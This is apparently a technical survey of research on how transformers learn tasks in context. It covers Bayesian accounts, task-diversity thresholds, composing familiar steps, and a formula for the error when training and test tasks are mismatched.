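They call the theorem's assumptions mild, but one of them can almost never hold. It requires the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$ from each single example to have no eigenvalue below 1, and in two or more dimensions such a matrix always has an eigenvalue of 0. Fortunately, another of their assumptions is enough on its own. It requires the example inputs to cover all directions equally, so that $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top=TI$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights vary around each center with variance $\tau^2$, the outputs under cluster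 $m$ are normally distributed around $Xw_m$, with covariance $\sigma^2I+\tau^2XX^\top$. In the directions where the clusters' predictions differ, this variance is $\sigma^2+T\tau^2$, which gives

$$\Psi_w=\frac{E_\beta-E_\alpha}{2(\sigma^2+T\tau^2)},\qquad E_m=\sum_{i=1}^T\big(y_i-w_m^\top x_i\big)^2$$

For example, with $\sigma^2=1$, $\tau^2=0.01$ and 20 examples, the odds in favor of a cluster are multiplied by about 150 if its total squared error is 12 lower than the other's. The formula compares only the two errors, so an ideal model can assign high probability to a cluster that fits badly if the alternatives fit even worse.

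When Wang and colleagues applied the theory to a test function outside the training family, clusters with lower error received more weight. However, they calculated these weights from a formula for the ideal model, so the result doesn't show that a trained transformer uses the same weights.

They also tried a version of the test on a language model. Each sentence could be classified by sentiment, by type (science, sports or arts) or by location, and the labels were meaningless strings such as "RqF". With more examples, the model's answers increasingly followed the criterion used to assign the labels. This result fits the low-test-error preference, but it would also fit most other accounts of successful in-context learning.

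### New labels for familiar classes

Language models can often classify film reviews when the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative", a labeling they were probably never trained on. They could do this without learning a new task, because a model that already recognizes positive reviews can find a similar review in the prompt and copy its label. Wang and colleagues designed experiments to distinguish retrieving a label from learning a rule.

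In their main version, a hidden linear function assigned each input to one of a few classes, and each class had an arbitrary label from a numbered list. A random shift changed the labels from prompt to prompt. They trained three transformers on different ranges of shifts, then tested them on labels that none had seen in training. Only the transformer trained on the widest range of shifts, 100 to 2,000, did well. It had learned to copy unfamiliar labels by training on many others.

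They then replaced the linear function with a quadratic one at test. All three transformers did badly, and training on the widest range of labels no longer helped. The correct label was usually in the prompt, but the transformers failed to identify which examples belonged to the same class as the query. Success with new labels therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a new rule for sorting inputs.

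In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found such a mechanism in three pretrained language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts paired sentences, such as restaurant complaints and compliments, with invented labels. In the middle layers, about 20 attention heads (parts of an attention layer that each compute their own weights) copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the matching label.

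Gao and Gao tested this account by changing the prompts and transferring internal activations between them. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label fell by 2.87. Replacing it with a sentence of the same class changed this difference by 0.08. So the model mostly used the sentence's class, which it could already recognize, rather than its other details.

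Gao and Gao nevertheless describe this as learning, because the model has to work out from the prompt which label goes with which class. That seems right, but the model learns only a small table of labels. Their main account covers tasks with two classes and up to 12 examples, and includes little about prompts in which the classes are new.

Tong and colleagues tested unfamiliar instructions by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model, examples of three-digit addition written with a multiplication sign. As the examples accumulated, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized. When the sign varied at random between examples, the probabilities kept fluctuating even after many examples. Their theory explains the difference by treating a consistent wrong sign as a fixed penalty, while each further example adds evidence for addition. With varying signs, the penalty can grow along with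 the evidence. The experiment used only one query, but it illustrates how a model can adapt to new notation for a task it already knows.

### Tests on language models

To test whether a language model can learn a new rule, Wang and colleagues built a word-classification task for Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model that represents each word as a vector of 4,096 numbers. They multiplied the first 30 of these numbers by a random matrix to get ten scores, and labeled the word by the highest score. The model's accuracy stayed close to 10%, the chance level. It did far better in a retrieval version of the task, which repeated the same ten word-label pairs. Llama-2-7B gave similar results.

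The paper attributes Llama's failure mainly to the novelty of the task, because a small GPT-2 model trained on such tasks could solve them. But GPT-2 had an easier version, in which each word vector contained only 20 numbers, so it never had to find 30 relevant numbers among 4,096, as Llama did. The matrix in Llama's task also had 300 unknown entries, whereas the retrieval version required no rule. Llama's failure therefore reflects the task's difficulty as well as its novelty.

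The earlier *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) points the other way. It gave OpenAI's Codex models 16-dimensional points, written as integers, from either side of a hidden linear boundary. With 16 examples of each class, the largest model could classify new points, while smaller ones failed. The rule was again linear and probably new to the model, but it applied to numbers that the model could read in the prompt.

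Newer tests have also given mixed results. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on random curves and surfaces drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The models received up to 49 noisy points from each curve or surface. Their errors generally approached those of a regression method that was given the distribution, and were far below those expected from copying the nearest example's output.

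The comparison with copying is weak evidence that the model learned the function. According to the stated settings, the noise had the same variance as the functions, 0.001. Even if an example had the same input as the query, copying its output would give an average error of about 0.036, the same as always predicting zero. A model could therefore beat the copying rule without learning anything about the function. The similarity to the regression method is better evidence, especially on smooth functions, where that method can learn most from the examples.

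*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 18 open models on formal languages, sets of strings defined by artificial rules. In-context ability varied widely between models and improved with size. What the models learned from one language carried over only to similar languages. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models often encode new meanings defined in a prompt but struggle to use them in a further task. Even the best reasoning models tested could not do so reliably.

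Successes are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which tasks the training text contained. When others report that language models can learn functions in context, Wang and colleagues reply that the models may have seen similar tasks in statistical data. This is possible, but if success counts as a sign that a task was familiar and failure as a sign that it was new, no result could count against their claim. Researchers need evidence about the training text that doesn't depend on how well the model did.

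### Building new tasks from familiar steps

A model may be able to perform an unfamiliar task by combining steps it already knows, but one of Wang's experiments suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. The experiment tested Llama-3-8B on ordinary tasks, such as finding antonyms or translating into French, but with all the answers spelled backward. The model could have found the usual answer and then reversed it, but more often it just reversed the query word. Reversing letters is awkward for a model that reads tokens, and the examples didn't show the intermediate answer.

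Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, found that showing intermediate steps can greatly improve performance on new tasks. Each task used two hidden positions in a string of ten bits, and the answer was 1 if exactly one of those positions contained a 1. The researchers trained transformers on some of the 45 possible tasks and tested them on others. When the examples gave only inputs and final answers, the models did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they had trained on. When the examples also gave the bit in the first of the two hidden positions before the final answer, the models became almost perfect on new tasks, provided they had trained on enough other tasks.

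They also worked out how many training tasks should be enough. Suppose a task has $T$ steps with $D$ options for each, which makes $D^T$ possible tasks. If we draw $n$ training tasks at random, the chance that a particular option never appears at a particular step is

$$\Big(1-\frac1D\Big)^n\le e^{-n/D}$$

With $n=D\ln(100DT)$ random tasks, the chance of missing a particular option at a particular step is at most $1/(100DT)$. There are $DT$ combinations of option and step, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 1%. With six steps and ten options each, there are a million possible tasks, but 87 random ones are enough to include every option at every step with at least 99% probability.

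Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that a suitable learning method could then handle almost any new combination, given enough data on each training task and enough examples at test. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn this method. The choice of training tasks also matters, because a training set can include 90% of the million tasks and still leave out every task that uses one particular option at one step.

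Tong and colleagues developed the same reply for language models. In their theory, an ideal model gives each task a prior probability based on its training data, then updates it using the examples in the prompt. If a task never occurs in training, its prior is zero, and no number of examples can raise it. Real models can behave differently, as Raventós and colleagues found for regression. But even an ideal model can perform the new task if a plan breaks it into steps that all occur in training.

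They assume that for each step $k$, the ideal model's probability of a wrong result is at most $\beta_ke^{-\alpha_kN}$ after $N$ examples. The rate $\alpha_k$ is high when the examples clearly distinguish the intended step from other familiar tasks, and $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of examples. The real model may also differ from the ideal one by $\varepsilon_k(N)$. The error for the whole task is then at most

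$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_ke^{-\alpha_kN}+\varepsilon_k(N)\Big]$$

More examples shrink the first term but not necessarily the second. If each of ten steps has a remaining model error of 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.1. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a standard way of adding up errors. The result also depends on a favorable setup, in which the examples show every intermediate result and each step has its own prompt.

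They illustrated the theory by teaching Llama-3.2-3B six-digit addition and then asking it to add seven-digit numbers. A good plan used only operations that the model had practiced, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by ten. For instance,

$$3{,}141{,}592+2{,}718{,}281=10\times(314{,}159+271{,}828)+(2+1)$$

The model did worse with a bad plan that required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps than when it answered directly. The theory predicts this, but the good plan also had another advantage, because the researchers gave the model 10,000 training examples for each operation in the good plan and none for the seven-digit additions.

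In both experiments, people chose the steps. Tong and colleagues treat finding a plan as a separate problem, but a model that sees only inputs and final answers must also solve it. Zhang's experiment with sums of waves suggests that practice can help, since a transformer trained on one kind of sum could fit others without seeing their parts separately in the prompt.

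## How varied must training tasks be before a model generalizes beyond them?

When a transformer is trained on a limited set of tasks, the training loss favors the Bayes predictor for those tasks, which can never learn a task outside them. Trained transformers sometimes do better than that predictor on new tasks, and whether they do depends largely on how diverse their training tasks were.

Researchers measure task diversity in two ways. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, and Goddard and colleagues varied how widely the tasks spread over the space of possible tasks. A million weight vectors that point in almost the same direction are diverse by the first measure but not by the second. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the number of tasks within one class of functions from the number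 of classes.

### A longer list of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ weight vectors, each defining one task, from an 8-dimensional standard normal distribution and trained an 8-layer transformer only on those tasks. Every prompt had fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25. The main experiment always used 128 million training prompts, so a larger $M$ meant fewer prompts per task.

They compared the transformer with two predictors. One was the Bayes predictor for the list, which averages the listed vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

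$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The tanh rule in the earlier one-dimensional example is this predictor when the list contains only 1 and −1. The other predictor was ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor for the normal distribution the list was drawn from.

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer performed like the list predictor, very well on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the transformer's error approached that of ridge regression on both listed and new tasks. The list predictor also approaches ridge regression, but needs far more tasks. Even with 32,768 vectors on the list, the closest one to a new vector is off by a squared distance of about 0.9 on average, while ridge regression's estimate from 15 examples is off by about 0.3.

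Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task to find where the behavior changed. For shorter lists of tasks, this made the transformer more like the list predictor, as expected from more training on a fixed list. Above a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it instead brought the transformer closer to ridge regression.

They call the transformer's behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because, compared with the Bayes predictor for the list of training tasks, the transformer did worse on those tasks and much better on new ones. The label is relative to that list, since ridge regression is itself a Bayes predictor for a different task distribution.

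The result doesn't seem to come from stopping training too early. Raventós and colleagues found that a smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which stayed the same when they trained it for four times as many steps. Below the threshold, this model first became more like ridge regression and then less like it, while above the threshold it kept getting closer. A blurred memory of the list doesn't explain the result either. When they replaced each listed vector in the Bayes predictor with a normal distribution around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, the transformer still did better.

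The threshold roughly doubled whenever the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. It also rose when the small transformer was deeper or wider, perhaps because a larger model can store more tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

All the new test tasks, however, came from the distribution that had generated the list, so the transformer had to fill the gaps between listed tasks but not go beyond the region they covered. When the list came from a Laplace distribution instead, the transformer learned the best predictor for that distribution. It had apparently inferred the source of its training tasks, which is different from learning a regression method that works for any weight vector. The transition itself may not depend on the test tasks coming from the training distribution, since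 *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds it regardless of the test distribution. That paper mainly studies how the alignment of training and test tasks affects error.

### A wider range of tasks

Goddard and colleagues left a region of tasks out of training. In their sphere experiment, the weight vectors had 10 entries and a length of 1, and each model trained only on a spherical cap, the part of the sphere within an angle $\phi$ of one pole. They trained 12 models on prompts of up to 50 examples, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then tested the models on bands 5° wide.

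With noiseless outputs, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Models trained on wider caps had low and nearly equal error in every band. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

These angles sound less generous than they are. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers nearly all of it:

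| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions | Squared error of the closest vector in the cap, for a task 175° from the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 75% | 94% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% | 0.47 |

The region left out of training at the transition is therefore only about 6% of the sphere. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the transition was still near 120° in 3 dimensions, where a cap of that size leaves out a quarter of the sphere. The transition also stayed near 120° for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

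The missing tasks are also closely related to the training tasks. Once the cap reaches 90°, every vector outside it is the negative of a vector inside it. If a model has learned that reversing the sign of every example output reverses the sign of the answer, it can solve all the missing tasks. OLS has this property, as does any other method that is linear in the outputs. This makes success near the opposite pole less surprising than it first appears. Success still isn't guaranteed, because a 90° cap wasn't wide enough for the model to generalize, even though it contains the negative of every missing task.

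### Why the Bayes predictor for the cap fails

The Bayes predictor for a cap works like the one for a list, except that it averages over every vector in the cap. Vectors outside the cap have a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can give them any weight. The average can't equal one of them either, because the average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. As the noise goes to zero, the predictor converges to the vector in the cap that best fits the examples, so the last column of the table gives the lowest error it can reach, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. That error is 0.85 even for a 120° cap, whereas the transformers trained on wider caps had low error. Goddard and colleagues also found some generalization outside the cap for caps of about 45° or wider.

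This answers the objection that a model trained on a restricted distribution must learn the best predictor for that distribution. The training loss suggests why the model could learn a different one. After 10 noiseless examples, OLS and the restricted Bayes predictor both solve every training task exactly. Knowing the shape of the cap improves only the first few predictions in a 50-example prompt, and it helps less as the cap gets wider. With noise, it helps at every prompt length, which may be why the transition comes later, though Goddard and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

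Transformers trained on narrow caps beat OLS on short prompts from their own caps, because knowing the training distribution helps when there are few examples. With a 15° cap, guessing the pole gives a squared error of at most 0.07 before the model has seen any examples, while OLS still has an expected error of 0.5 after five. On long prompts from its cap, the 15° model did worse than OLS. The models trained on wide caps performed much like OLS, except that their error didn't fall to exactly zero after 10 examples.

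### Combining number and spread

To study both kinds of diversity together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on finite lists of 4 to 2,048 vectors, drawn from caps of all 12 sizes. They counted an error as low if it was below 1% of the largest possible error, and found three regimes:

| Training tasks | Tasks the model could solve |
|---|---|
| Too few | Only those on the list |
| Many, from a narrow cap | New ones inside the cap |
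| Many, from a wide cap | New ones anywhere on the sphere |

The boundary of the last regime ran diagonally across the diagram, so the cap width a model needed depended on the number of tasks. These task counts are not directly comparable with the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768. Raventós and colleagues used noisy data and looked for the point where more training moves a model toward ridge regression, whereas the 480-model diagram uses a fixed error cutoff.

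Similar transitions appeared in other problems. For classifying inputs by the sign of $w^\top x$, the transition came at about 135°. For small ReLU networks with 12 parameters, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on whether the researchers drew all the parameters from one sphere or each layer's parameters from a separate sphere. Models trained on linear functions from caps of at least 45° also handled weight vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length 1.

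Goddard and colleagues also restricted the inputs, instead of the weight vectors, to a cap and found a noisier transition near 105°. They suggest that the transformers of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz failed on shifted inputs because their training inputs weren't diverse enough. This is plausible, but the shift Ahuja and Lopez-Paz used also made the inputs much larger, while inputs drawn from a cap on a sphere differ only in direction.

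### Directions missing from training

In experiments by Hill and colleagues, transformers failed when the test weight vectors were orthogonal to all the training vectors. Goddard and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similarity between the training and test tasks. Kwon and colleagues give a more precise account for one layer of linear attention, using training vectors from several low-dimensional subspaces. In their account, generalization depends on whether the test vector lies in the span of those subspaces, meaning that it is a sum of vectors from them.

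Suppose half the training tasks use only the first input and the other half only the second. A task that adds the two inputs never occurs in training, yet the layer can learn it. With standard normal inputs, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches $w$ as the prompt gets longer. Training teaches the layer to keep the parts of this average that lie in the span of the training tasks and drop the rest. If $P$ is the projection onto the span, the prediction approaches $x_{\text{query}}^\top Pw$, and the expected squared error is

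$$\lVert w-Pw\rVert^2+\sigma^2$$

For any task in the span, only the noise $\sigma^2$ remains. Kwon and colleagues prove this for two subspaces and then for any number. They also prove that if the test tasks come from a $q$-dimensional subspace tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

however long the prompt. With $q=10$ and a tilt of 30°, the excess error is 2.5, a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The theorem assumes that training contains nothing at all in the missing directions. In the same model, even slight variation there would be enough if the training prompts were long enough.

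A 6-layer GPT-2 model trained on two 5-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space showed the same pattern. With long prompts, its error was close to zero throughout the span of the two subspaces and matched the formula outside it. This is more surprising than the theorem, because a deep transformer doesn't have to treat all combinations of training tasks alike. The Bayes predictor for the two subspaces would assign zero probability to tasks that are in the span but in neither subspace.

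Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span "a fundamental limitation of ICL", but a theorem about one linear layer and experiments with small transformers don't support so broad a claim. Training on tasks that span the whole space also doesn't guarantee generalization. The 64 random vectors on one of Raventós's shorter lists span all 8 dimensions, and a 15° cap spans all 10 dimensions of its space, yet the transformers trained on them failed on most new tasks. A single linear layer can't store a list of tasks, so a theory of that layer can't explain why a deeper transformer sometimes stores one.

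The nonlinear results are harder to reconcile with earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues trained a transformer on multiples of three separate cosine waves and report low error on combinations of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on single waves did badly on most sums of waves. Prompt length may account for some of the difference, since Kwon's GPT-2 experiments used up to 150 examples, while Zhang and Wang's reported errors are for 31 to 40. The failure on sums of lines and waves in Yadlowsky's experiment is easier to explain, because the waves had random frequencies and so didn't span a small space of functions.

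### Two methods inside one model

A model might also use one method for familiar tasks and another for new ones. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this inside small transformers trained on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each item depends only on the one before). In each case, three frequent tasks made up 90% of the training prompts, and a varying number of rare tasks made up the rest.

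A task vector here is the typical shift in the model's internal activations for one task, not a regression weight vector. On familiar tasks, the activations were close to an average of the task vectors, with weights that closely matched the tasks' Bayesian probabilities. With enough rare tasks in training, the model could also handle new tasks, and its activations on these moved in directions nearly orthogonal to the task vectors.

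Two random directions in a large space are usually almost orthogonal, so the geometry alone is weak evidence. The stronger test was to remove each set of directions and measure how much of the benefit of context disappeared:

| Problem | Task-vector directions removed: familiar tasks | Task-vector directions removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: familiar tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
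|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

A value of 100% means the model lost everything it had gained from context, and higher values mean it did even worse. Yan and colleagues found the second set of directions by searching for ones that mattered for rare tasks, so some effect on new tasks was expected. But removing them barely affected the familiar tasks, and removing the same number of random directions had an effect of only 2% to 3%. The two abilities therefore depend on largely separate parts of the model's activations.

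Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this shows where the information for new tasks is, but not how the model computes an answer from it. They also found similar geometry in most of 12 pretrained language models, but didn't intervene on those models. The new regression tasks were again linear functions.

### Whether the ability lasts

Models can also lose the ability to generalize as training continues. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on finite sets of Markov chains and found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the models memorized the training chains. Between the two, they learned to predict new chains but later lost that ability as they memorized the training set. This period of generalization lengthened rapidly as the number of chains approached the second threshold,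 so Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above it the ability lasts indefinitely.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) report a less optimistic result in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. They trained transformers on artificial documents, each made of random words from one of $D$ fixed topics. A model can predict the next word for any topic by counting the words so far, or it can memorize the topics and work out which one the document uses. With enough topics, the transformers learned to count first and later specialized in the training topics, at which point their loss on new topics rose again.

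In their theory, more topics postpone this loss but don't prevent it, because a flexible enough model with unlimited data and training must eventually specialize. Specialization becomes possible when the number of training words greatly exceeds $DK$, where $D$ is the number of topics and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. $DK$ is roughly the number of probabilities that define the topics.

The same kind of count for regression suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't set the threshold. A list of 32,768 vectors in 8 dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers, and Raventós's main training run included about 2 billion outputs, or nearly 8,000 for each number. That should be more than enough to identify the list, yet the transformer didn't specialize to it. Something about its capacity or training must have prevented this, at least for the length of the experiment.

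Researchers disagree about whether model capacity or the amount of data per task matters more. Gibson and colleagues attribute their second threshold to limited capacity, because the model could no longer reliably store and retrieve the chains. Yan and colleagues emphasize data per task. When they kept this amount fixed as they added rare tasks, the shift toward general learning disappeared over the range they could test, while making the model wider only delayed the shift. The experiments used different tasks and training mixtures, so each explanation could be right in its own setting. Either way, a diversity threshold applies only to a particular model and amount of training.

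### The structure that training and test tasks share

In all the linear regression experiments, the test tasks are linear too. The model may have to find a weight vector in an unfamiliar region, but it never has to infer that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, because that is true in every training prompt. More diverse weight vectors can teach a model to rely less on which vectors are common, but they give it no examples of any other kind of rule. This fits the earlier finding of Wang and colleagues that even a million linear weight vectors, at least 30 times Raventós's threshold, didn't help with quadratic functions or ReLU networks.

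Training tasks therefore have to vary in the same ways that the test tasks will differ from them. Spreading out the weight vectors in training helps a model handle new weight vectors, and adding sums of waves helps it handle other sums. For regression, researchers can choose what to vary because they know what the tasks have in common. Raventós and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of diversity may likewise let language models solve tasks quite unlike their training text. They acknowledge, however, that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure the diversity of those tasks.

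## Can the error caused by a mismatch be predicted?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to test a model to find out whether it would perform well on new tasks. For one layer of linear attention, they can calculate the test error in advance. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had solved the case where the training weights vary equally in all directions. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues derive a formula for the test error when the training and test weights vary differently across directions.

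### A formula for one linear layer

The training weight vectors have mean zero and a covariance matrix $C_{\text{train}}$, which records how much they vary in each direction. The test weight vectors have their own covariance matrix $C_{\text{test}}$. Call a direction strong if the training weights vary a lot along it, and weak if they vary little. The inputs vary equally in all directions, both in training and at test. The formula is for large problems, and splits the error into two terms:

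$$\text{test error}\approx e_{\text{scalar}}+e_{\text{misalign}},\qquad e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}K\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The scalar term covers the noise and the random error from a short prompt. It depends on how much the test weights vary in total but not on the direction, which matters only in the misalignment term. The matrix $K$ depends only on training and assigns each direction a penalty, which is higher for weaker directions. The trace adds up these penalties, weighting each by how much the test tasks vary in that direction.

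$K$ is simplest when the layer has trained on unlimited prompts and tasks:

$$K=s^2\,(C_{\text{train}}+sI)^{-2},\qquad s=\frac{d}{\ell}\,\big(\sigma^2+c_{\text{train}}\big)$$

The prompt has $\ell$ examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $c_{\text{train}}$ is the average training variance per direction. A large $s$ means that the prompt gives an unreliable estimate of the weights. In a direction with training variance $\lambda$, the layer keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+s)$ of the weight it estimates from the prompt. It loses the remaining $s/(\lambda+s)$, and the penalty is the square of that fraction. Ridge regression shrinks its estimates in much the same way.

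With limited data but more than $d^2$ training prompts, the full version is

$$K=qF-s^2F',\qquad F=(A\,C_{\text{train}}+sI)^{-1}$$

where $F'$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $s$. The number $A$ rises from 0 toward 1 as the number of training tasks grows, because a few sample tasks reveal little about $C_{\text{train}}$. The number $q$ is proportional to the error on the training tasks and goes to zero with more training prompts.

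### A two-dimensional example

For intuition, Letey and colleagues offer a simpler measure as an analogy to the full formula:

$$m=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, and the training weights have variance 1.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. Now compare two test distributions with the same total variance of 2. One varies only in the strong direction and the other only in the weak one:

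$$m_{\text{strong}}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{2}{1.6}+\tfrac{0}{0.4}\Big)=0.625,\qquad m_{\text{weak}}=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{0}{1.6}+\tfrac{2}{0.4}\Big)=2.5$$

If the test distribution equals the training distribution, the measure is 1.

The measure ignores noise, prompt length and the amount of training data. To see how much this matters, we can put the same pattern into the full formula. That formula needs many dimensions, so we give half of them a training variance of 1.6 and the other half 0.4. With unlimited training data, no noise and two examples per dimension, $s$ is 0.5. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

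| Where the test weights vary | Simple measure | Misalignment term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in strong directions | 0.625 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| As in training | 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Only in weak directions | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The simple measure predicts the order of the errors correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. It is four times as high for weak directions as for strong ones, while the error is only twice as high.

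This layer has lower error on some mismatched tests than on a matched one. Letey and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance and more than $d^2$ training prompts, the error is lowest when the test weights vary only along the strongest training direction. They conjecture that the same holds with fewer prompts.

### When more training tasks make things worse

We might expect more training tasks to help, or at least do no harm. In one set of simulations, which agreed with the formula, Letey and colleagues used 120 dimensions whose training variance fell evenly from almost 2 to almost 0. They tested the layer on tasks that varied along a single direction. Their settings give these errors at the two extremes of the formula:

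| Test tasks | Far fewer training tasks than dimensions | Unlimited training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest direction only | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Same distribution as training | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Weakest direction only | 1.02 | 1.39 |

With very few training tasks, the layer barely uses the prompt and does about as well as if it always predicted zero. With more tasks, it learns to rely on the prompt, which helps when the test task lies in a strong direction. When the test task lies in the weakest direction, the layer still discards nearly all of the weight it estimates there. A short prompt also makes the other directions look relevant when they aren't, and the layer now uses them in its prediction, so it does worse than if it ignored the prompt.

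Training on the test distribution isn't always best. Letey and colleagues considered weights whose variance in the $i$-th strongest direction is proportional to $i^{-p}$, and set $p=0.9$ at test time. When there were few training tasks, training with a somewhat larger $p$ reduced the test error. The layer then learned the main directions well instead of learning all of them badly. If $p$ was too large, training covered too few directions.

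This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. It must disappear with unlimited tasks and prompts, because matched training then minimizes the test error directly. The result therefore applies when data is scarce. It comes from the formula for the linear layer, and the paper doesn't report the same comparison for a transformer.

### Does the formula work for transformers?

Letey and colleagues tested the misalignment term on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained on 1,600 prompts of 40 examples each in 20 dimensions. They kept the shape of the training distribution fixed and varied the test distribution. They then used rank correlation to calculate how well each measure ordered the transformer's errors, with 1 meaning a perfect order.

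| Measure | Rank correlation with the error |
|---|---|
| Misalignment term | 0.99 |
| Version that uses only $F$ | 0.98 |
| Simple measure | 0.96 |
| Centered kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity | 0.39 |

This is a good result for a formula derived from a much simpler model. But the formula could get the ranking right and still get the size of the errors wrong, and the simple measure did almost as well. The test was also fairly easy, because all the tasks were linear and the test distributions varied along the same axes as the training distribution.

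A more serious limitation is that covariance doesn't determine what a deeper transformer learns. The formula treats weights of 1 and −1 like standard normal weights, but Panwar's transformer learned to exploit the ±1 pattern.

The formula also seems not to predict how many training tasks a deeper transformer needs. With long prompts and plenty of data, the layer's behavior changes sharply once the number of training tasks reaches the number of dimensions along which they vary. In Raventós's 8-dimensional problem, that change would come at about 8 tasks, but the transformer needed more than 16,000.

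### Heavy-tailed training distributions

Covariance also doesn't measure how often extreme tasks occur in training. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies how heavy tails affect in-context learning. One of its examples is Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

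The earlier one-dimensional example shows the benefit of training on heavier-tailed weights. After one example with $x=1$ and $y=10$, an ideal model trained on standard normal weights predicts 5. If the training weights come from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, the ideal model predicts about 9.6, because a weight near 10 is rare in its training distribution but not practically impossible.

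Azizian and Hasan prove a general version. Let $\pi(\theta^*)$ be the training density at the true task $\theta^*$. After $T$ examples, the average divergence between the true task and the tasks that the ideal model still considers plausible is at most

$$\frac{c}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}+O\Big(\frac{\log T}{T}\Big)$$

for a constant $c$. For a weight of 10, the logarithm is about 51 under the normal distribution and 10 under the t-distribution. The ideal model trained on normal weights would thus need about five times as many examples to make this term equally small. For weights between −3 and 3, the two logarithms differ by less than 1.

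Heavy tails are a disadvantage when training includes few tasks, because a small sample represents the extremes poorly. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks. For small $\delta$, a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ includes a factor of $\delta^{-1/q}$, where a lower $q$ means heavier tails. With $\delta=0.01$, this factor is 10 for a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 1.7 for one with 10.

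Their regression experiments fit this trade-off. When every training prompt had a new task, training on normally distributed weights worked best for small shifts in the average test weight, and training on heavy-tailed weights worked best for large shifts. With few training tasks, the models trained on heavy-tailed weights lost their advantage. In another experiment, the models predicted random processes with a long memory. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the longest memory but barely changed it for the one with the shortest.

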